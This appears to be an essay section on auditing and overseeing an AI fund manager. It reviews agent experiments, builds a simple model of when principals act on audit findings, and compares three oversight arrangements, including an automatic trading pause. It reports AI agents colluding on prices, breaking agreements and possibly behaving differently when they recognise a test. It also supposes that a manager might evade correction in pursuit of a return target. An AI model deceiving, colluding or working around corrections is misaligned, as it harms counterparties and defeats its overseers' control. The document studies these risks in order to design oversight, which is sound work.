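A fund could let its manager read published audit reports along with company news. The manager might then correct a fault before the board met. Anthropic's agents once agreed to a contract that fixed the price of onions months in advance. When an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts, they cancelled the plan.

The same agents also believed false claims. During a vote on a name for the AI boss, a staff member said, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for one option. The shopkeeper accepted this and eventually announced that an employee had been elected the real chief executive. A manager that acted on any text resembling an audit finding would be easy to mislead with a forged one, so the fund would have to confirm where each report came from.

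Even if a report is genuine, a manager that treated every recommendation as an order would in effect let the auditors choose some of the investments without a decision by the board. It would be safer for the manager to propose a response and wait for the board's approval, but whether the finding changed anything would then depend on the board again.

The manager's written response would also be weak evidence of what it would do. Barton and colleagues repeated trading scenarios with the tokens' names swapped. The models chose tokens with animal names more often than others, although their explanations cited market data. Auditors would learn more by comparing the fund's trades before and after the finding than by reading the manager's account of them.

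### Behaviour in a test

Auditors might prefer to test the manager by giving it data from an invented market in which following the mandate would mean giving up a profit. The result would be useful only if the manager behaved the same way whether or not it recognised the test.

Recent simulations leave this uncertain. Andon Labs, the company that ran the shop experiments with Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 run competing vending machines for a simulated year. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), the models coordinated their prices by email, and GPT-5.6 Sol soon undercut the minimum it had proposed. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*, an undated trade article, adds that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements and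 that the models knew they were in a simulation.

If the models did know they were in a simulation, they may have treated it as a game in which bluffing was harmless, or they may be willing to deceive real suppliers too. To find out which, Andon Labs would have to run the same models in a business the models believed was real. Epoch AI, which tracks AI capabilities, notes that scores on the current version of the benchmark, Vending-Bench 2, are averages of five runs per model. Averaging does not solve the problem, because the models could recognise the simulation in all five runs. Barton and colleagues had earlier run a play-money market with 36,651 agents, and did not count it as evidence of how agents would handle real funds.

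Tests in live markets are more realistic, but they mostly compare performance. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) ran 21 models for 50 trading days. *When Agents Trade* (2025) found that some agents traded profitably but none did best across all assets. The later agents that Barton and colleagues studied lost money overall and made a profit on 41% of their completed trades, compared with 50% for a sample of ordinary traders. *AutoVend* (2026) points out that it is hard to tell from final results why agents succeed or fail. It is even harder to tell from them whether an agent would obey a limit after being corrected, and a manager can make money while breaking its mandate.

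The fund's trading records would therefore be better evidence than a staged test. Auditors could examine a random sample of real trades without announcing which ones, much as Brazil's lottery kept mayors from predicting where auditors would go. The manager could not prepare for the check because the trades would already have happened.

### A manager without a career

Some people would expect an AI manager to follow audit advice better than officials do, because it has no career or department to protect. Australian officials sometimes recorded work as complete when it was not, and an AI system has no obvious reason to do that for the sake of its reputation. The 21-day event supports this view for simple settings, since the agents did roughly what the settings called for.

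Others reply that publicity works on officials because they fear embarrassment. Nobody can embarrass an AI manager, so a finding about it has no effect until a person changes an instruction, a note, a limit or the model. The reply is right about publicity, and the shop's discounts suggest that advice alone is not enough either. But the lack of embarrassment is not a strong objection to using AI, because a board can change software without having to persuade it.

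A board may leave the response to an audit finding to the system, assuming that the system has considered more information than the auditors. Board members may also use the system as an excuse, telling a committee that the machine chose the trades. Either response would make the finding less effective than it would be against a human manager, whom a committee could call as a witness.

Good records would make it harder for a board to blame the machine for a loss that the board's own instructions caused. In the 21-day event, the platform kept each owner's instructions, the exact text sent to the model, the order the model produced, the result of the checks and the final trade. Barton and colleagues could use these records to tell a bad instruction from one that the model had misunderstood. Auditors would need a right to see such records. Malaysia's auditors lacked that right in practice when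 1MDB kept them out of its computers.

### What the principals weigh

A simple model makes it easier to see when a finding would move the principals. Suppose they act on it if

v + p × r + q × s > c

Here v is the principals' own benefit from fixing the problem, p is the chance of a committee hearing, r is what the principals would lose from a hearing, q is the chance of a sanction, s is the size of the sanction, and c is the cost of the fix. The numbers in the table are invented. In the table, c is always 10 and there is no sanction, so q × s is zero.

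| Situation | v | p × r | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing unlikely (p = 0.1, r = 20) | 4 | 2 | 6 | No action |
| Hearing fairly likely (p = 0.4, r = 20) | 4 | 8 | 12 | Action |
| Same chance, but blaming the AI halves the loss (p = 0.4, r = 10) | 4 | 4 | 8 | No action |
| Hearing certain, but the fix would expose the principals (p = 1, r = 20) | −15 | 20 | 5 | No action |

With the figures in the first row, the principals act once the chance of a hearing rises above 0.3. A committee can therefore change the outcome without any power to punish, if the principals think it is likely enough to call them. That effect can disappear if they can blame the machine. The last row resembles 1MDB, where the person who could order a fix was also implicated. In that row, the principals don't act even when a hearing is certain.

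A sanction could make up for an unlikely hearing, but only if the principals think it might happen. In the first row, q × s would have to exceed 4. If principals judged the chance of a sanction by South Africa's municipalities, where there was one certificate of debt for 516 notices, the sanction would change their decision only if they stood to lose more than 2,000 from it, over 100 times what they would lose from a hearing. Real officials may overestimate the chance, or worry about the steps before a certificate, so they may respond more than this suggests.

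For the AI manager, r and s are zero because it loses nothing from a hearing or a fine. Its own benefit v and cost c are normally zero too, since it gains nothing personally from a better-run fund and has no pride or budget to lose. Acting then has no net benefit for the manager, so the finding produces no action. The manager also has no reason to resist once somebody does act.

This changes if the manager has a target. Suppose it is instructed to earn the highest possible return, and the auditors want it to sell its most profitable holding. Selling would lower its expected score, so the cost c reappears. The manager might then look for a way around the correction, even if it had no fear of the auditors or loyalty to the fund.

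### One breach under three arrangements

Suppose a $10 billion public fund may put no more than 5% of its money into any one company. Its AI manager holds 4% in a technology company and another 4% in that company's separately listed subsidiary. The fund's software counts them as two companies, but the auditors count them as one group and find that the fund holds 8%, $300 million over the limit. The mandate does not specify which method is right. Funds worry about this kind of risk. Invesco's *Sovereign investors prioritise resilience, diversification amid heightened global uncertainty* (2026) reports that 52% of sovereign wealth funds named market concentration as the main portfolio risk of AI-related investments.

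To fix the breach, the board would have to decide how to count holdings, asking the ministry to clarify the mandate if necessary. Engineers would then change the automatic check on orders, and the manager would gradually sell the shares above the limit. Telling the manager to hold up to 5% in any group would be simpler, but agents that treated "up to 33%" as a target might treat 5% the same way and buy more of everything else.

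Under the simplest arrangement, the auditors publish the finding and nobody has to answer it. The manager keeps counting two companies and may buy more of both. If the chance of a hearing is 0.1, the board gains 6 from a fix that costs 10, so it does nothing. Publishing the finding costs little and leaves the board fully responsible. It might still work if newspapers compared the fund with others, as researchers did when they ranked facial analysis products. But most people who read the report cannot fix the problem, and those who can have little reason to. Other investors would also learn that the fund might have to sell $300 million of shares, and could sell their own first. The public could then lose money because of the finding without the problem being fixed.

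Under the next arrangement, the ministry names one person, perhaps the chief investment officer, to answer to the public accounts committee for what the manager does, as a British accounting officer does for a department. Six months after the report, the committee recalls that person and asks for the trading records. If this raises the chance of a hearing to 0.4, the fix becomes worth making. The named person also has a harder time blaming the machine, because answering for it is part of the job.

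One objection is that this is unfair to the officer, who would have to answer for thousands of trades chosen by a system, some of which may be hard to explain. The officer could end up taking the blame without having control. The arrangement is defensible only if the officer has the power to change the limits and stop the trading.

Another objection is that the officer may announce a review instead of fixing the problem. Suppose the officer loses 1 by announcing a review, which cuts the chance of a hearing from 0.4 to 0.1. The officer then loses 8 on average by doing nothing, 6 by fixing the problem (10 less the benefit of 4), and 3 by announcing a review (1 plus an average of 2 from the remaining chance of a hearing), so the review brings the smallest loss. The committee could prevent this by holding the recall hearing whatever the officer announces. With the chance back at 0.4, the officer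 would lose 9 by announcing a review, and fixing the problem would again bring the smallest loss. But the recall still comes after six months, and the manager could make many more trades by then.

Under the third arrangement, the trading system pauses the disputed trades until the board replies, much as a bid protest can hold up a US government contract. It blocks further purchases of the two companies' shares but allows sales, and it doesn't affect the rest of the fund. The manager must comply at once because the pause is a hard limit. Delay also starts to hurt the principals. If they lose 1 unit for each week of the pause, then after four weeks waiting is worse for them than fixing the problem, even if a hearing is unlikely.

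However, the board only has to reply, which may be much easier than fixing the problem. It could reject the finding in writing on the first day and let the purchases resume. The pause would have produced a prompt decision with reasons, which is more than many audit offices get, but the problem would remain uncorrected. The committee would still have to decide whether the reasons were good.

The main objection to the pause is that it involves the auditors in managing the fund. If the shares rose by 10% while the manager could not buy, the board would blame the auditors, who might then avoid raising doubtful cases. The board could also say that it was only following the auditors' lead. Letting the chair lift the pause by giving written reasons, like the override in US bid protests, would reduce the harm but also the pressure to act on the finding. Because the pause follows automatically from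 the finding, it works much like a direct sanction, so its success would not show that findings alone are enough.

The pause also has to work technically, and OpenAI's automatic stop did not work in September 2026. The auditors would need to see the trading system reject a real order for the disputed shares before they relied on the pause.
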